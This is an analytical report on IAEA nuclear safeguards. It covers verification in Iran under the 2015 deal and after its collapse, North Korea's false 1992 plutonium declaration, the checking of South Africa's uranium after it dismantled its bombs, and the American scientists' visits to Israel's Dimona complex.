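At Natanz, the IAEA installed a new instrument to check the 3.67% enrichment limit around the clock. A gamma-ray detector on a pipe measures the uranium-235 passing through, while pressure and temperature sensors give the total amount of uranium gas. The device calculates the enrichment level from these two figures, according to the IAEA, so inspectors needed to take fewer samples. Electronic seals transmitted their status to inspectors' offices at the sites, and inspectors could visit Natanz and Fordow daily if they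 asked.

By early 2018 inspectors were spending a combined 3,000 days a year in Iran, twice as many as in 2013, according to the IAEA. They had attached about 2,000 seals, and their cameras took hundreds of thousands of pictures a day. They had made more than 60 visits under the Additional Protocol and entered more than 190 buildings since the deal took effect, World Nuclear News reported in *IAEA confirms Iranian cooperation*. The agency later put the cost of the protocol and the deal's extra checks at €10.4 million a year, in 2025 prices.

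### Twenty-four days

The deal also set a procedure for inspecting places Iran had not declared. If the IAEA suspected forbidden activity at such a place, it first had to tell Iran why and ask for an explanation. If the answer was unsatisfactory, it could request access in writing. Iran and the agency then had 14 days to agree on a visit or another way to settle the question. If they failed, a commission of the deal's eight participants had 7 days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had 3 days to do it.

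A decision on access needed five votes. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union together had five, so Iran, Russia and China could not block access. This arrangement was much stronger than the agency's ordinary power to call for a special inspection.

Critics thought 24 days would give Iran time to clean a site. The Arms Control Association (2021) replied that Iran was highly unlikely to remove every trace of nuclear material in that time and that others would notice the attempt. Iran's history supports this reply for uranium. Iran had about five months in 2003 to rebuild the Kalaye workshop in Tehran before inspectors could take samples, and they still found enriched uranium particles. The reply is weaker for explosives tests and other design work without uranium, which leave little for swipe samples to detect. The 24 days also began only when inspectors formally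 requested access, and the annex set no deadline for the questions and answers before that request.

Access to military sites was also disputed. The annex did not exempt military bases, but it barred access requests aimed at interfering with Iran's military or national security activities, which gave Iran an argument for refusing. In 2017 the United States pressed the agency to request access to military bases, according to the Financial Tribune, an Iranian newspaper. Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's Director General, defended the inspections as the most robust in the world, and in March 2018 he said that inspectors had been able to visit every place they needed to. His statement covers only the visits the agency chose to request, so it does not show how Iran would have responded to a demand to enter a sensitive base.

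### Expiry dates

Critics objected even more to the expiry dates, which ran from January 2016.

| Commitment | Length | Planned end |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Enrichment limit of 3.67%, stock limit of 300 kg, no enrichment at Fordow | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Accounts of rotor tubes and bellows | 20 years | January 2036 |
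| Tracking of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | January 2041 |
| Early notice of new nuclear plants | As long as Iran's safeguards agreement lasts | None |

The deal's checks were to continue after its limits on enriched uranium expired. After 2031 Iran could lawfully have used better centrifuges, which the deal had allowed it to develop, to build up a large stock of enriched uranium while inspectors watched. Other governments would have been well informed, but Iran would have been able to make a bomb quickly. The bans on weapon design work had no expiry date, but the annex provided no routine checks for them.

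Supporters could reply that Iran would still have been a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that 15 years of restraint was better than none. Both sides were predicting what Iran would do in the 2030s, and the deal collapsed long before either prediction could be tested.

### Compliance, then withdrawal

The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments, for example in a *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano* in May 2018. The main recorded lapse was a small one in 2016, when Iran held more heavy water than the deal's figure of 130 tonnes. Iran argued that the figure was only a guideline, and the annex does call it an estimate of Iran's needs. The participants' commission settled the dispute.

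The agency confirmed that Iran was meeting the deal's terms and that declared material was in peaceful use, but it was still evaluating whether Iran had undeclared material. It later concluded that, during the deal's first two years, Iran had stored equipment or material from its old weapon programme in a warehouse at Turquzabad in Tehran, which the agency had not found despite the closest monitoring in the system's history.

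President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He did not base the decision on any finding by inspectors that Iran had exceeded the deal's limits. The withdrawal also left the remaining Western participants with four votes in the access procedure, one fewer than they needed to overrule Iran.

### Leaving the deal step by step

Iran kept to the deal for another year. On 8 May 2019 it began to drop its commitments one at a time, and that July it exceeded both the 300 kg and the 3.67% limits. On 23 February 2021 it stopped carrying out the deal altogether, including the Additional Protocol. Inspectors lost access to the centrifuge workshops and to places Iran had not declared. In April 2021 Iran began enriching to 60%, which no other treaty member without nuclear weapons has done.

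For a time Iran left the IAEA's monitoring equipment in place but did not always let the agency reach it. The Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, quotes Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor, as telling the Board that this was seriously compromising the agency's ability to maintain continuity of knowledge. In June 2022 Iran removed all the cameras and other devices the agency had installed under the deal.

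The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes the loss as permanent for several parts of the programme, including centrifuge rotors and ore concentrate. If Iran put every camera back, inspectors could count the rotors it showed them, but they could not establish how many it had made while the cameras were gone or whether it had kept some elsewhere.

However, Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement stayed in force, so inspectors continued to visit the enrichment plants and measure what they produced. Iran even gave the agency advance notice of some steps. *Iran's use of advanced enrichment centrifuges raises concerns* (American Nuclear Society, 2022) reports that Iran notified the agency about two weeks before publicly announcing that it was enriching to 20% with more advanced centrifuges at Fordow. A September analysis in The Cipher Brief (2022), based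 on the agency's figures, found that Fordow's monthly output of uranium enriched to 20% had risen from 19.9 to 29 kg.

### Enough for about ten bombs

By June 2025 Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges installed and about 9,900 kg of enriched uranium, almost 50 times what the deal allowed. The table covers the uranium held as gas ready for further enrichment, which was over 90% of the total. To convert amounts to significant quantities, it uses 25 kg of uranium-235 per significant quantity for the top two rows and the agency's 75 kg threshold for low-enriched uranium for the others.

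| Enriched up to | Uranium | Uranium-235, at most | Significant quantities, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 440.9 kg | 265 kg | 10.6 |
| 20% | 184.1 kg | 37 kg | 1.5 |
| 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 301 kg | 4.0 |
| 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 48 kg | 0.6 |

Grossi said Iran's 60% stock could allow it to build as many as ten bombs, but that this did not mean Iran had one, according to AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The number would be several times higher under the lower per-bomb thresholds that American critics proposed in the 1990s. In the four weeks before the bombing, the 60% stock grew by 32.3 kg, or roughly one significant quantity every five weeks.

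Enriching uranium from 60% to the 90% that weapon designers prefer takes little further work, because reaching 60% has already removed most of the unwanted uranium-238. Natural uranium contains about 140 kg of uranium-238 for each kilogram of uranium-235. Uranium enriched to 60% contains about 0.7 kg, and uranium enriched to 90% about 0.1 kg.

Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg themselves, and the agency estimated the rest from the plants' operating records. Inspectors were in the Natanz pilot plant on 11 June 2025, two days before the first air raids.

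### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025, the day the Board found Iran in non-compliance over its older hidden work, Iran told the IAEA it intended to set up a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency planned to inspect it the next day, but Israel attacked that morning and the visit never took place.

The United States joined the raids on 22 June, and they ended on 24 June. They damaged seven plants that had held nuclear material, including all three enrichment plants known to be working. On the first day of the raids, Iran's foreign minister wrote to Grossi that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied that Iran must declare any material it moved. The agency had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety by the end of the month, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with it.

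In September Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections. On 28 September, six UN resolutions that the deal had set aside came back into force, along with their sanctions and a demand that Iran stop enriching. Iran called the Cairo agreement void, but it still allowed inspectors into almost all the undamaged sites in Tehran that autumn, as Grossi said in remarks reported by the Iranian news agency IMNA (*IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran*). On 20 November the Board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium, and Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement the same day.

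### Tunnels at Isfahan

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to the Board, describes how little the agency could learn from outside. Before the raids, Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60% in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. By early February 2026, satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic near the entrance. The images could not show what the vehicles carried, so on 6 February the agency asked to check the tunnels and the new enrichment plant. Iran answered that both had been "subjected to illegal military attacks".

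The agency then offered to start with the plant's design papers, at Iran's nuclear headquarters in Tehran if necessary, but that offer did not lead to a visit either. Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. Two days after the second meeting, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

The new war killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. It also damaged a heavy-water plant, the entrance buildings of the main plant at Natanz, and a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr, Iran's only working nuclear power station. The agency stopped its inspections again and did not return until the start of June, when it visited Bushehr.

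A 14-point memorandum that month set out agreements in principle to end the war, and Grossi expected inspections to resume, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). They did not resume at the bombed sites. In August Iran demanded an agreed protocol for inspecting sites under wartime conditions, according to Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026).

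In September the Board sent the case to the UN Security Council, its first referral of Iran in 20 years. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) notes that observers saw the step as largely symbolic, because China and Russia can veto sanctions.

On 13 November 2026 the agency told member states that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. Inspectors still had access only to Bushehr, which they had visited again in September. The agency also did not know exactly where the new enrichment plant was. Reuters reported that diplomats thought it was in the Isfahan tunnels. Grossi had said in March that a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was probably there too. In early December Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that no IAEA inspectors were in the country and that the new Leader had not authorised talks (Press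 TV, *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks*, 2026).

### Legal duty and the fear of more bombs

In a joint statement that September, Britain, France, Germany and the United States argued that Iran could not suspend its obligations under the safeguards agreement in any circumstances (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). They also pointed out that the agency saw no technical or nuclear safety reason to keep inspectors away, and that the Board had waited more than a year before the referral. At the Board meeting on 19 November, they accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

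Iran does not dispute that it has obligations. In letters from the November report, as described by AP, it promised to resume full inspections once conditions allowed. It argued that this was impossible while the American president was openly threatening to bomb its nuclear sites. At the same Board meeting, its ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)). Iran also wants the IAEA to condemn the attacks. Grossi has said that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities and has cited resolutions that treat attacks on peaceful facilities as violations of international law, but Iran does not consider this enough.

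Iran also complained to the agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and warned that others might disclose or exploit inspection data. When inspectors confirm where the uranium is, they obtain the information an attacker would most want. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts that a state in this position will refuse openness, even if it would otherwise accept a deal.

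The Western governments are right about the law, because the agreement contains no exception for war or threats. But Iran's fear is reasonable for the hidden uranium, since either a visit or a written report would reveal its location. That fear is a much weaker reason for closing the ten declared facilities outside Bushehr that the June 2025 raids did not touch. Their locations are already public, and Iran let inspectors into several of them in autumn 2025, after it had been bombed once.

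The legal case is also politically weaker because one of the four governments demanding access had bombed the sites it wanted inspected. Britain, France and Germany have stressed that they took no part in the strikes, but that offers Iran little protection.

### Detection after the benefits had gone

Inspectors missed Iraq's enrichment programme, but they measured Iran's build-up of enriched uranium after 2019 almost to the kilogram. In the deterrence formula, the chance of detecting this declared work was close to 100%. The near-certainty of detection did not stop Iran, because the United States had already withdrawn much of what Iran stood to lose. Iran may even have wanted inspectors to see the uranium, since a government can bargain with a stockpile that others know it has.

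Iran exceeded the deal's main limits only after the United States had left, so there is no evidence that the monitoring or the limits were failing before then. That favours the deal's supporters on this point, but its critics were also right that it was fragile. It depended on the choices of individual governments, and the United States ended its part in a day while inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying.

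Because inspectors can lose access suddenly, the deal's limit on Iran's uranium stockpile mattered as much as the cameras. When inspectors left in June 2025, they lost track of up to 265 kg of uranium-235, enriched close to weapon grade. If Iran had still been at the deal's limit, they would have lost track of about 7 kg, in fuel-grade uranium that needed far more enrichment to reach weapon grade. The agency's guidelines call for checking highly enriched uranium every month, but by the November 2026 Board meeting Iran's stockpile had gone unchecked for 17 months.

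## North Korea and South Africa: checking a first declaration

In North Korea and South Africa, inspectors had to work out what each country had produced before inspections began, whereas in Iran they lost track of uranium they had already measured. South Africa's comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect in September 1991 and North Korea's in April 1992. By then both countries had made bomb material at plants that inspectors had never visited, and their first lists of nuclear material had to include it. South Africa's list turned out to be essentially complete, but North Korea's was almost certainly false.

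### Working out what a plant once made

Checking a list against the nuclear material in storage shows only that the listed items exist. To find out whether the list is complete, inspectors estimate how much material the plants made and compare that with the declared stock.

To estimate how much plutonium a reactor has made, inspectors start with how much heat it has produced. A reactor like North Korea's, which uses natural uranium and graphite, makes roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium for each megawatt of heat it sustains for a day. North Korea's small reactor at Yongbyon produces up to about 25 megawatts, so it could make 6 or 7 kg in 300 days at full power, a little under one significant quantity. Inspectors can check the power logs against the fuel, because the fuel's mix of isotopes changes the longer it stays in the reactor.

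The uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant must equal what comes out plus any losses. Suppose a plant turns 288 kg of natural uranium into 1 kg enriched to 90% and 287 kg of depleted uranium. If the depleted uranium is 0.4% uranium-235, it contains about 1.15 kg of the isotope, which is more than the 0.9 kg in the product. If the true level is 0.36%, another 0.11 kg is unaccounted for, equal to about 13% of the uranium-235 in the product. A small error in measuring the depleted uranium therefore causes a large uncertainty about the amount of bomb material.

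### North Korea's 90 grams

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 but took more than six years to bring its safeguards agreement into force. In May 1992 it declared about 90 grams of plutonium, roughly a ninetieth of a significant quantity. It said it had reprocessed fuel from the small reactor only once, in 1990, at a plant it called the Radiochemical Laboratory.

Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste. By July the results conflicted with the declaration, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

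One test used the share of plutonium-240, which rises the longer fuel stays in a reactor. Plutonium from a batch of fuel should have the same share as the traces left in that batch's waste. In North Korea the two did not match, and the plutonium did not fit the fuel's declared history either. According to an IAEA fact sheet, this suggested that the country had plutonium it had not declared.

Another test dated the plutonium's separation from spent fuel. Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the build-up starts again from zero. About 5% of the plutonium-241 decays within one year, and nearly 14% within three. Samples from a single batch should all give the same date, but those from Yongbyon pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

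North Korea offered an innocent explanation in a paper that the United Nations (1995) circulated to treaty members. It wrote that it had put solution from a basic plutonium-extraction experiment into the waste tank, and had told the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, about this in May 1992. That could explain why the waste did not match the product, but not why the product did not match the fuel it supposedly came from.

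The tests could not show how much plutonium was missing from the declaration. In January 1993 the agency told North Korea that the undeclared amount might be "grams or kilograms". To narrow that range, inspectors needed the rest of the waste, which would indicate how much fuel North Korea had dissolved.

### The inspection North Korea refused

The United States gave the agency satellite images of two structures that North Korea had left out of its declaration. Both were of a type normally used to store nuclear waste, and North Korea had tried to disguise them with trees and other camouflage, according to the United Nations. Inspectors had briefly visited one of them in September 1992. They saw a one-storey building under military control, and learned only later that it probably had another level underground.

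North Korea refused to let inspectors return and take samples, objecting that the sites were military and that the agency was using information from another country. The agency replied that its doubts came from its own samples, and that a military label did not exempt a site from inspection. Blix requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993, and the Board backed him on 25 February. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the NPT, and on 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

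Inspectors found the first contradictions within only about two months, and the Board acted within a year of the first inspection. But the Council merely asked North Korea to reconsider, and inspectors never entered the underground level. They had detected a false declaration but could not establish what it concealed.

North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it was due to take effect. WISE, an anti-nuclear information service, reported at the time that under the Western interpretation North Korea was still a member with all its duties. North Korea maintained that it had left and had only suspended the withdrawal's effect so that it could talk to the United States.

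In the spring of 1994, North Korea removed about 8,000 fuel rods from the small reactor and did not let inspectors select and measure rods as they came out. The rods' positions in the reactor and their isotopes would have helped show whether this was the reactor's first load of fuel, as North Korea claimed, or a replacement for fuel it had secretly reprocessed. Workers then mixed up the rods, which destroyed much of that evidence.

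### Eight years under a freeze

The United States considered bombing Yongbyon, but in October 1994 it signed the Agreed Framework with North Korea. North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme. In return, an American-led consortium would build two power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material and supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first was ready. North Korea did not have to allow full inspection of its past nuclear activities until a significant part of the reactor project was complete.

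From November 1994 to December 2002 the IAEA always had inspectors at Yongbyon. They monitored the freeze at five facilities: the small reactor, the fuel plant, the Radiochemical Laboratory and two much larger reactors that North Korea had been building. The 8,000 rods stayed in sealed containers in a storage pond.

Inspectors made much less progress on checking North Korea's first declaration. After talks in January 1996, North Korea was still declining important inspection measures and had not agreed to preserve the information needed to check the declaration, according to the United Nations (1996).

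The freeze also did not cover uranium enrichment. In a 1992 declaration, reproduced in the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*, North and South Korea had promised each other not to have enrichment or reprocessing plants, but they never agreed on how to inspect each other. In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea with evidence that it was secretly trying to enrich uranium. The officials said their hosts admitted it, but North Korea denied having done so. The consortium stopped the oil shipments, and in December North Korea removed the agency's seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors.

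### Leaving the treaty

On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of the three months' notice in 1993. The treaty has no provision for suspending a notice and resuming it ten years later, so the argument is weak. But defeating it would only have let other governments delay the withdrawal until April, when a fresh notice would have expired.

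Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have never settled whether North Korea left it. An IAEA list updated in March 2026 still includes North Korea's 1992 safeguards agreement. The country's diplomats in Vienna said in September 2025 that the agency had "no legal right" to interfere in a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026).

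A state can escape comprehensive safeguards by withdrawing from the treaty, because its safeguards agreement lasts only as long as its membership. It can build plants and accumulate material as a member, then leave and keep both. North Korea also had an older, facility-specific agreement from 1977, which its comprehensive agreement had suspended, but the older one covered only a research reactor and a small test assembly, according to the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024).

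Leaving the treaty does not excuse earlier violations, so other governments could still have punished North Korea. The Board reported it to the Security Council again in February 2003, but the Council did not impose sanctions over the withdrawal. North Korea reprocessed the stored rods, which contained perhaps 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, and tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006. The Council first imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme after that test.

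Inspectors returned in July 2007 under another deal, to monitor plants that North Korea had shut down or sealed, and had to leave again in April 2009. In November 2010, North Korea showed a visiting American physicist, Siegfried Hecker, a modern centrifuge hall at Yongbyon, which his hosts said contained 2,000 centrifuges. The hall was in a building at the fuel plant, where inspectors had worked until the previous year. Equipping it so quickly would have been very hard without practice at another site, which inspectors had never seen.

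### Did the freeze buy years or reward cheating?

Defenders of the 1994 deal can point to plutonium that North Korea never made. Running at full power, the small reactor could have produced around 50 kg in those eight years. The two larger reactors would together have had 50 times its electrical capacity and could have made more than 200 kg a year, or over 25 significant quantities. North Korea stopped building them under the deal and has never resumed. Its first nuclear test came 14 years after inspectors caught the false declaration.

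Critics reply that North Korea had broken its safeguards agreement and still received oil and the promise of two reactors, while the inspection it had refused was put off for years. In the deterrence formula, the loss from being caught, C, had become a gain, and other governments could conclude that they too might be rewarded for a violation. North Korea also used those years to work on centrifuges.

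The critics are right that the deal was a poor deterrent, but they need to show that something better was available in 1994. China was reluctant to support sanctions, and an air strike could have started a war within artillery range of Seoul. Neither sanctions nor a strike would have reliably got inspectors into the waste sites.

The deal's limited coverage was a more serious fault, because inspectors monitored plutonium but did not verify North Korea's promise on enrichment. Even so, the way the deal ended supports its defenders. The plutonium for North Korea's first bombs came from rods that inspectors had guarded until the deal collapsed, while its enrichment programme was probably still years from producing much. The United States had good reason to object to the centrifuges, but the plutonium was the more immediate danger, and the deal's collapse left North Korea free to use it.

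### What the agency can see now

Inspectors have not been in North Korea since 2009. The IAEA follows the programme through satellite images and published material, including the government's own photographs, and has to infer what is happening inside the buildings.

| What the agency saw | What it inferred |
|---|---|
| Cooling water flowing from the small reactor, with a pause of up to 26 days in autumn 2023 | The reactor was running, with a normal break between cycles |
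| Steam and melted river ice near a newer reactor, December 2023 | That reactor had started up |
| A steam plant operating beside the Radiochemical Laboratory, summer 2023 | Waste treatment or maintenance |
| State media photographs of centrifuges, matched with images of a building under construction | A second enrichment plant at Yongbyon |

The agency reported the last of these on 28 August 2026. The new building has centrifuges on two floors and could hold up to 28 cascades (groups of connected centrifuges). The agency also found signs that an annex at another enrichment site, Kangson near Pyongyang, had started operating in January. On 18 November, Grossi told the Board that North Korea had built a further extension to its original Yongbyon plant in about six weeks (The Straits Times, *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility*, 2026).

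Satellites are good at revealing construction. CSIS, an American research institute, dates the start of work on the new Yongbyon building to mid-December 2024, and Grossi mentioned the building publicly in June 2025, noting its likeness to Kangson. But the agency identified it as an enrichment plant only after North Korea published pictures of its leader, Kim Jong Un, touring inside it in June 2026. A government that wanted to hide the building's purpose would not have released those pictures.

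Financial News (2026) reported that the agency could not confirm the number, performance or operating rate of the centrifuges. Without those figures, nobody can calculate how much uranium the plants produce.

Plutonium production also continues. The agency assessed that North Korea had reprocessed fuel from the small reactor again in 2025, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025). In April 2026 Grossi cited an estimate of a few dozen warheads (Euronews, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists put the number at about 60 in March, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*.

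### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa built its weapons before it joined the NPT, so making them did not violate the treaty. Facility-specific safeguards covered its power station and research reactor, but not the pilot enrichment plant at Pelindaba, near Pretoria, which made the material for the bombs.

South Africa secretly began work on nuclear explosives in 1971, officially for use in mining. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the government turned this into a weapons programme in 1974. Stumpf (1995), who headed the country's Atomic Energy Corporation, dates the official change to about 1977. The first bomb was ready in November 1979, and by the end of 1989 South Africa had six, plus the uranium core for a seventh. They were gun-type weapons, which fire one piece of highly enriched uranium into another and are the simplest kind to design.

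Stumpf puts the cost of the weapons programme at about $200 million, roughly a fifth of the lowest estimate for Iraq's. A country content with a few crude bombs may therefore leave far fewer signs for foreign intelligence than Iraq did. South Africa's main exposure came in August 1977, when foreign powers noticed, supposedly from satellite images, that it was preparing a test site in the Kalahari desert. The government abandoned the site under foreign pressure but kept building bombs for another twelve years.

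President F. W. de Klerk ordered an end to the programme in late 1989. Stumpf, who chaired the dismantling committee, explains that the threat from Cuban and Soviet forces in the region had faded and that political reform had made treaty membership worthwhile. The last uranium from the weapons returned to the Atomic Energy Corporation on the night of 5 September 1991, eleven days before the safeguards agreement took effect. South Africa could then list all the weapons' uranium as ordinary nuclear material without mentioning the bombs.

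### Closing the uranium account

According to *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (Albright, 2015), the pilot plant made about 990 kg of highly enriched uranium, with an average enrichment of 68%. The weapons programme received 478 kg of the most enriched material, and 385 kg of that went into the seven cores. Each core thus contained about 55 kg of uranium, with almost twice as much uranium-235 as the IAEA's threshold for one bomb.

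Inspectors had to decide whether 990 kg was the true total. The plant had left more than 270 cylinders of depleted uranium, which together contained far more uranium-235 than the enriched product. Managers had considered the depleted uranium nearly worthless and had never measured it accurately. Its enrichment was uncertain by 15.6%, so an estimate of the uranium-235 in the product could be wrong by as much as 256 kg, enough for about five more bombs of the South African design.

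The inspectors therefore needed evidence that did not depend on the cylinders. A plant can enrich uranium only while its machinery is running and using power, so the inspectors compared the declared output with electricity use since 1980, registers of uranium going in and out, and logs of which stages were working. Shutdowns were particularly informative. One began in August 1979, when a runaway chemical reaction in the process gas stopped the plant, which did not deliver highly enriched uranium again until July 1981. Technical reports on losses specific to the South African process helped explain where some of the uranium had gone.

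The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported "apparent" discrepancies at both the pilot plant and a larger plant that made reactor fuel, but found no evidence that anything was missing from the declaration. A year later, after examining many thousands of records, the team had reduced the pilot plant's discrepancy to a level that normal measurement error could explain, and had calculated that the plant could have made about as much highly enriched uranium as South Africa had declared. The team had given the larger plant lower priority and had not yet resolved its discrepancy.

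The agency called its conclusion "reasonable", and the evidence didn't support a much stronger word, because errors of this size could still have hidden enough uranium for a bomb. The agency drew its assurance from the agreement among many separate records. A forger would have had to alter power bills, shift logs and stock registers consistently over some fifteen years. Albright reports that the agency then spent years measuring small quantities of uranium in thousands of waste drums, which raised the declared total slightly.

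### What inspectors had not been told

De Klerk revealed the bombs on 24 March 1993, sixteen months after inspections began. Inspectors already suspected a weapons programme, partly because South Africa had a large stock of weapon-grade uranium metal. They had asked to see two of the sites involved and received innocent explanations.

| Place | South Africa's explanation in 1992 | What emerged in 1993 |
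|---|---|---|
| A metal building at Vastrap, in the Kalahari | An air force store and workshop | The site had two shafts for underground nuclear tests, with a shed over one of them |
| Building 5000 at Pelindaba | An abandoned laboratory for reactor research | Early bomb work had included an experimental facility of the same kind |
| A site near Mosselbay | The planned location of a research reactor | The reactor was to be able to make plutonium and tritium for weapons |

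At Vastrap the inspectors noticed a large concrete ramp on the floor of the building, took samples and found no evidence of nuclear testing. South Africa had never carried out a test there, but the inspectors had probably stood within a few metres of a test shaft without knowing it.

Stumpf argues that South Africa had no duty to reveal a programme it had already ended, because the treaty applies only from the date a state joins. The government also feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq. Stumpf's legal argument holds for the dismantled bombs, but it does not excuse misleading answers to inspectors who were checking whether the declaration was complete.

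South Africa had also destroyed most of the weapons documents, finishing the day before de Klerk's speech. Inspectors checking the dismantling found brief handwritten lists of the parts removed from the deliverable bombs, and the serial numbers they checked on surviving parts matched the logbooks kept during construction. But South Africa had no dismantling records for its first bomb or for experimental models, and none for the natural and depleted uranium it had used in experiments. Inspectors could therefore trace the highly enriched uranium much better than the hardware.

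The inspection team recommended destroying drawings and key parts because they could have helped someone else build a bomb. It advised keeping the remaining records for only three months, in case further questions came up. In July 1993 inspectors watched workers fill the Kalahari shafts with sand and reinforced concrete.

### Access to records and staff

By the autumn of 1992 the agency had found discrepancies in both countries that it could not explain. It told South Africa that the first set of operating records was not enough, and the government handed over more. Safeguards agreements require states to keep records for only five years, but the Atomic Energy Corporation still had many from the mid-1970s, along with staff who could explain them. It had also invited inspectors to go "anywhere, any time, any place – within reason". When the agency asked North Korea for operating records and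 two visits, the government gave notice that it was leaving the treaty.

Exposing a false declaration takes much less cooperation than confirming a true one. A few samples that North Korea provided were enough to contradict its declaration, because one batch of plutonium cannot have several separation dates. To confirm South Africa's account, the agency sent 22 missions, made more than 150 inspections and still had to rely on judgement. If South Africa had burned its plant records as well as its bomb drawings, the agency might never have been able to confirm that its declaration was honest.

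The two governments also wanted different things from inspectors. South Africa had already given up its weapons and needed the agency's verdict to win back trade and diplomatic acceptance. Stumpf nevertheless complains of unnecessary foreign pressure, which he thinks could have derailed the investigation in other circumstances. North Korea wanted to keep its plutonium, so it had little to gain from an accurate account, and refusing inspectors access did it less harm than granting access would have.

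## Israel, India and Pakistan: weapons built outside the treaty

Israel, India and Pakistan, unlike South Africa, never joined the NPT or let inspectors check all of their nuclear material, so their bombs are little evidence of how well comprehensive safeguards work. Their cases do show how weaker arrangements performed, including promises to suppliers, inspection of single plants and visits by a friendly government. None of these arrangements stopped a country from building a bomb, and the governments that could have enforced them usually put other goals first.

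### Eight visits to Dimona

Israel began building a nuclear complex near the desert town of Dimona in the late 1950s, under a secret agreement with France. The United States discovered it in late 1960. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion then told the Israeli parliament that it was a research reactor for industry, agriculture, health and science. *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025) counts eight visits to the complex by American scientists between 1961 and 1969.

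The first visit, in May 1961, was a guided tour of an unfinished site. The two scientists left "satisfied that nothing was concealed from them", according to Cohen and Burr's *Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem*. Their hosts had said the reactor's power could probably be doubled later, which would let it make more plutonium, but the visitors attributed this to cautious design.

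The second visit, in September 1962, lasted about 40 minutes. An Israeli host was driving two American scientists back from the Dead Sea and suggested stopping at Dimona as they passed. The Americans weren't sure whether they were guests or inspectors. The Israelis offered a fuller look the next morning, but accepting would have delayed the scientists' journey home by four days.

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy pushed for something closer to real inspection of Israel's reactor. He demanded two visits a year and warned that American support for Israel could be "seriously jeopardized" without reliable information, according to the National Security Archive (2019). The timetable was based on how often the fuel would be changed, which was about every two years for research but about every six months for making weapons plutonium. With only one visit a year, a whole load of fuel could go in and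 come out unseen. According to an American document from that year, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program*, the IAEA's own minimum for a reactor of this size was also two inspections a year, with far more controls than Israel would allow.

Ben-Gurion's successor, Levi Eshkol, agreed to regular visits but never to the two a year that Kennedy wanted. Even Kennedy's terms fell short of safeguards. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) supplied the visitors, and one of its officials pointed out that they would lack the operating records needed for material accounting, so they could not confirm that the material was being used peacefully. The AEC was also reluctant to send its regular safeguards inspectors, who already checked a small American-supplied reactor elsewhere in Israel, because other governments might take them for spies.

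| Visit | Conditions | What the visitors concluded |
|---|---|---|
| May 1961 | Guided tour, reactor unfinished | Peaceful, nothing concealed |
| September 1962 | About 40 minutes, some buildings not entered | A research reactor |
| January 1964 | One day, about 11 hours | Research for now; two or three years from a first device after a decision to build one |
| January 1965 | One day, though the Americans had asked for two | No weapons programme likely in the near term |
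| 1966 | One of the yearly visits | A "bare possibility" of about 3 kg of plutonium since the previous visit |
| April 1967 | One of the yearly visits | No reprocessing plant, finished or under construction |
| July 1969 | Heavily restricted | No full examination possible |

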